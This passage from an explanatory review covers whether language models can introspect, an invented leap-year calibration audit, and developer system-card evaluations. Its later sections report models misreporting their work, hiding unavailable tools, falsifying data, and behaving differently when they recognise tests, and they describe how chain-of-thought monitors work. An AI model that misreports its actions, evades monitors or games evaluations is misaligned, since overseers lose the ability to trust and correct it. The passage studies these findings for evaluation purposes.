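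The study's main weakness is that the prompts asked about English rather than about the model's own probabilities, so a model could answer well by using its knowledge of grammar, without trying to report on itself. The researchers also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. Still, the result shows that a model's judgment of a sentence isn't a reliable report of the probabilities it uses when writing.

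Singh and colleagues re-examined two other kinds of evidence. In the first, Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted short descriptions of good and bad behaviour into two groups according to a model's hidden states. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new sentences, apparently by detecting its own states. But simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

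They found the same problem in a study of conflicts between a model's knowledge and a document, for example over whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. The models had to predict which of three groups their internal strength of belief fell into, and they were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers given only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time. In both cases, the model could have succeeded without privileged access.

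Lindsey's experiment tests privileged access, because the injection doesn't appear in the text. Singh and colleagues question what the model detects, because in Lindsey's trials "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. They added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

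Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, but they often classified altered prompts as injections too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed at about chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three options. The models may therefore have detected only that something was odd.

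*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that a concept has been injected into their internal activity without reliably identifying the concept. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could control their internal states. Four models repeated a fixed sentence and tried to raise a score that depended on their hidden states, without being told how it was calculated. Any effects were small and varied between models and datasets.

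### Whether useful reports need introspection

A model that mistakes an altered prompt for an injection may still have access to its internal states. The prompt changes those states too, so a report that something is unusual could be accurate even if the model gets the cause wrong. A person can correctly report feeling dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or medication. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them.

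They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of his experiments, he injected an unrelated concept into those models as they read a sentence. The models could name the concept and still copy the sentence exactly, which suggests some ability to distinguish the injected concept from the text. However, the injection could have simply made them more likely to mention the concept.

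Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation, as in Binder's results, gives the model privileged access, because the prompt alone doesn't reveal the simulated answer. But they don't count it as second-order computation, since the model only has to produce its usual answer internally and extract a property from it.

How a model produces a self-report may not matter to an evaluator. If the leap-year model could accurately report that it would call 2100 a leap year, the report would be useful even if the model produced it by simulating itself. But the evaluator could get the same information with about the same effort by asking the model whether 2100 is a leap year. Under a strict reading of the effort-based definition, self-simulation would therefore not count as introspection, although Song and colleagues cite Binder's study as evidence of privileged access.

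Self-simulation could be more useful for explanations. A model could internally compare its answers for 2100 and 2104, find them the same, and report that it ignores century years. That explanation would be accurate and wouldn't need any second-order computation. None of these studies shows a model doing this, and the failures on long outputs suggest that it would work only for short answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable. That fits the evidence, since the positive results of Binder and Plunkett depended on special training, and Lindsey's models failed on most trials.

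### What either view implies for understanding

Even if the sceptics are right that models don't introspect, a model can still understand a task. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models that judged grammar well, both in the probabilities they assigned and in the answers they stated, even though the two often disagreed. A model's failure to introspect is therefore no evidence that it can't use a rule.

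On the opposing view, an accurate self-report still doesn't show understanding. The models in Plunkett's study reported preferences about condos that the researchers had chosen at random, so the accuracy of those reports isn't evidence that the models understood condos.

The dispute affects how much weight an evaluator should give to a model's description of its own method. If models have some access to their internal states, the description is worth investigating. If they don't, it may be no better than a guess from someone who knows how people usually solve such problems. In both cases, the evaluator has to check it against the model's answers or its internal activity.

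Internal evidence can help an evaluator choose which questions to ask. If researchers traced how a model decides whether 2024 is a leap year and found only a path that checks divisibility by 4, they would next ask it about 2100 and 2200. Wrong answers would confirm that the model uses the shortcut. If it got both right, the tracing probably missed part of the computation, or the model handles century years by a path that 2024 doesn't activate.

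## Auditing one model on one skill and reporting the result

An audit applies these tests to a specific claim about one model. Suppose the claim is that the model can use the leap-year rule to answer questions about spans of years. Before collecting data, the evaluator decides to count it as evidence against the claim if accuracy clearly falls on questions that require the same rule but are posed in a less familiar way.

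All the results in this example are invented. The model first answers 200 questions in a familiar form, such as "How many leap years are there from 1888 to 1908?" The answer is five, because 1900 wasn't a leap year. It then answers 200 questions in a changed form, such as "A club meets only on 29 February. It first met in 1888. In what year did it hold its fifth meeting?" The answer is 1908. The shortcut of treating every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gives six for the first question and 1904 for the second.

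After each answer, the evaluator asks the model how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100%.

| | Familiar form | Changed form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 184 of 200 | 122 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 61% |
| Average confidence | 93% | 90% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 1 point | 29 points |
| Sampling error of the accuracy (95%) | about 4 points either way | about 7 points either way |

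The sampling error for the changed questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times0.39}{200}}\approx 0.068$$

The 29-point gap is therefore far too large to be due to chance. The 1-point gap is imprecise, since the familiar results are compatible with anything from about 3 points of underconfidence to 5 points of overconfidence.

This formula assumes the 200 questions are independent. If the evaluator wrote them from 20 templates, ten questions each, the model may tend to get a whole template right or wrong. With $m$ questions per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between results on the same template, the sampling error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For $m=10$ and $\rho=0.3$, the error rises from 7 points to about 13. The model would still be clearly overconfident, but the evaluator would have a much less precise estimate of by how much.

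In 50 other conversations, the evaluator asks the model to state the rule, and the model is correct 48 times (96%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 99%). Because all 50 attempts answer the same question, they show that the model can reliably state this rule, but not whether it can state others.

### Why the two sets need separate scores

Over all 400 questions, the model's accuracy is 76.5% and its average confidence is 91.5%. The 15-point gap describes neither set. It also depends on how many questions of each kind the evaluator happened to write. If a share $w$ of the questions is in the familiar form, the gap in percentage points is

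$$1\times w+29\times(1-w)$$

A test with 95% familiar questions would give a gap of 2.4 points, and most readers would call the model well calibrated.

Pooling can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose the model states 93% for every familiar question and 90% for every changed one. The AUROC is then 0.5 within each set but 0.72 in the pooled data, because most of the wrong answers are in the set with slightly lower confidence. At most, its confidence reflects that the changed questions are a little less familiar.

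### Which checks to run next

The data don't yet establish that the model knows the rule but can't transfer it to a new form. Suppose that 16 of the familiar questions and 78 of the changed ones span a century year that wasn't a leap year, such as 1900. A model that used only the divide-by-4 shortcut, and made no other mistakes, would get exactly 184 familiar questions and 122 changed ones right, even though the new wording had no effect on it.

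The evaluator should start with checks that are cheap and could overturn the main result:

1. Read all 94 wrong answers and a sample of the right ones. A faulty marker could have produced much of the difference.
2. Sort the questions by whether the shortcut gives the right answer, and see how many of the wrong answers are the ones it would give. This needs no new data.
3. Write matched questions that ask about the same years in both forms, half of them spanning an exceptional century year.
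4. Repeat a random sample of questions ten times each, to distinguish occasional slips from stable errors. The sample should include questions the model got right, because some of the failures were bad luck and repeating only those would make the model look better than it is.
5. Ask the changed questions again with the rule in the prompt, to check for a failure of recall.
6. Reword the request for confidence, to see whether the average of 90% depends on the prompt.

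The matched questions are the most useful new test because the two main explanations predict different results:

| Questions | If the model uses the shortcut | If the changed form is the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar form, no exceptional century | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Familiar form, exceptional century | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Changed form, no exceptional century | Mostly right | Often wrong |
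| Changed form, exceptional century | Mostly wrong | Often wrong |

Other checks depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. To claim that the model's confidence reflects its own knowledge, the evaluator needs to compare the model with others on the same questions. To claim that the model knows how it reached its answers, the evaluator needs to test whether its explanations predict its later answers. Tracing the model's internal activity takes a lot of work, so it makes most sense when two accounts of the model's behavior still predict the same answers after these checks.

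An evaluator who only wants to know whether to trust the model's confidence on changed questions can also stop early. Once the marking and the confidence prompt have been checked and found sound, the evaluator can answer no without finding the cause of the errors.

### What each pattern of results supports

The next table gives the strongest claim that each possible pattern of these three measurements would support, assuming the marking is sound.

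| Pattern of results | Strongest claim | Explanations still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and calibrated on familiar questions; no others tried | The model answers this kind of question reliably, and its average confidence is about right | Memorised answers; a shortcut that works on these questions; confidence that tracks general difficulty |
| Accurate on familiar questions only; confident on both sets; states the rule correctly (the invented audit) | The model can state the rule but doesn't apply it reliably to the changed questions, and its average confidence gives almost no warning | A shortcut; more exceptional cases in the changed set; trouble with the wording; random slips |
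| As above, but confidence falls along with accuracy | The model doesn't apply the rule reliably to the changed questions, but its lower average confidence is a useful warning | Lower confidence on anything unusual, whether or not the answer is right |
| Accurate on both sets, including exceptional cases; states the rule correctly | The model can state the rule and use it in both forms | Training on similar questions; failure in forms nobody tried |
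| Accurate on both sets, including exceptional cases; states the rule wrongly | The model can use the rule in both forms but doesn't state it correctly when asked | A confusing request for the rule; a judge that is too strict; a different method that gives the same answers |
| Inaccurate on both sets; states the rule correctly | The model can state the rule but doesn't use it reliably in either form | Failure to recall the rule when answering; inability to apply it |

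None of these patterns supports a claim about how the model reached its answers. Even in the fourth row, the model may have counted leap years by some method other than the rule it stated.

### What the evaluator has to report

A reader can't interpret the 29-point gap without knowing how the evaluator got it. The report should state at least the following:

- **Elicitation prompt.** This means the exact wording, whether the model gave its confidence before or after answering, whether it reasoned first, and which version and settings the evaluator used.
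- **Item source.** The evaluator should say who wrote the questions, how many templates they used, and how many questions in each set span an exceptional century year.
- **Possible training exposure.** Leap-year questions are common online, so the model has almost certainly seen some like the familiar ones. The evaluator might have written the club questions in the week of the test, but similar puzzles could still be in the training data.
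- **Abstention rule.** Suppose 20 of the 78 failures on the changed questions were refusals. Counting them as wrong gives 61%, while leaving them out gives 122 of 180, or 68%.
- **Judge.** If a program marked the answers, the report should say how often it disagreed with a person. A judge that rejects one right answer in 20 would turn a true accuracy of 64% into 61%.
- **Uncertainty.** Besides the intervals, readers need to know how many prompts the evaluator tried. If there were six and the report gives only the one with the largest gap, the interval is too narrow.

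Before any further checks, a fair conclusion for the invented audit would be: "The model stated the leap-year rule correctly in 48 of 50 trials but answered only 61% of our changed questions correctly, with 90% average confidence. We don't yet know whether the wording or the century years caused the errors."

### What developers measure

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it before release. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this in their paper on whether explanations help an observer, and they attribute the problem to what they call a vanishing signal. Earlier tests looked for failures, such as following a planted hint or making an obvious reasoning error. As models improve, these failures become rarer, so the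 tests have less to measure.

Their own measure should keep working because it scores how much an explanation helps. They also reported its results roughly as an audit should, repeating the analysis with different observers, prompts and baselines and giving intervals. For example, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations misled every observer (95% interval 7.0 to 8.5), compared with 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's (5.7 to 7.1). The intervals show that the difference is only a little larger than the sampling error.

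Anthropic's later system cards have sections on honesty. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, this section covers factual hallucinations, uncritical reporting of flawed results, and MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise says it believes. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. For the April card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested how the model responds to questions with false premises.

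"Calibration" can have a broader meaning in these cards. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model could meet that definition by saying "I'm not sure" at the right times, even if only half the answers it gave with 80% confidence were correct. The definition is closer to good abstention than to the agreement between confidence and accuracy in the invented audit.

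OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives how often Astra makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations likely to cause errors.

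This choice also complicates the comparison between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of all questions wrong, but their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of questions the old model always gets wrong, the old model would fail every time and the new one only 10% of the time. If the reported conversations came mainly from models similar to Sol, some of Astra's advantage could arise this way. Neither measure compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

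### Checking what a model says it did

Other tests in OpenAI's cards compare a model's account of its work with a record of that work. One counts misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as a claim to have run a check that the model never ran. Another gives the model a task that needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable, and counts how often the model fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was more than four times Astra's on the first test and more than ten times on the second.

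These tests avoid the main difficulty in judging self-explanations, because the evaluator knows what happened. But they only cover outward actions, so a model could report every search accurately and still explain incorrectly how it added two numbers.

OpenAI has kept testing this kind of honesty, but progress hasn't been steady. The October update in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on "blocker deception". Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

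OpenAI's closest equivalent to a faithfulness test measures monitorability, or how well a monitoring system can detect misbehaviour. In one version, a monitor sees only the input and the model's chain of thought, and the monitor's score is the share of misbehaviour it catches. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than earlier models'. Telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

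A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. It might reveal every attempt to cheat but describe ordinary calculations wrongly, and a monitor looking for cheating would not flag those errors. The result still matters for an audit, because if a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the steps it does write may have had little effect on the answer.

### Models that know they are being tested

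A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and suggests treating affected results much like those from a test the model saw in training. An audit should report signs of metagaming and whether the model may have seen the test in training.

In one study, OpenAI had Astra and Sol each take the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and also fewer for minor problems, including concealing its uncertainty. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had shown awareness, the reduction in flags for serious misbehaviour was about 57%, so awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the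 improvement. But this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results in the same card. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra had mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest effort levels, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Anthropic likewise reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more common with Sonnet 5 than with earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

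### How much the published details allow

Developers sometimes give enough detail for a reader to check a score. On a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 68.2 before an adjustment for length and 64.7 after it. The rule deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters:

$$68.2-1.47\times\frac{3185-2000}{500}\approx64.7$$

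OpenAI also recorded in the card's change log that it had corrected Astra's medical scores after finding a mistake in the test setup.

The choice of model version also affects the result. Anthropic tested several versions of Sonnet 5 for dangerous biological abilities and reported the highest score on each test, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger. In a calibration audit, reporting the best result from several versions would make the model look better calibrated than the version people use.

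Most of the conclusions in these cards are that a new model makes fewer errors, or misreports its work less often, than the one before it. The tests described here support these comparisons better than they support a claim that a model understands a particular rule. None of them pairs familiar questions with altered versions that need the same rule and reports the model's confidence on each.

Comparing models from different developers is harder still. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards may not be comparable with new ones, because the questions, policies and judges change. Outside tests such as AA-Omniscience use the same questions and scoring rule for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This makes the models' abstention easier to compare, but not their calibration.
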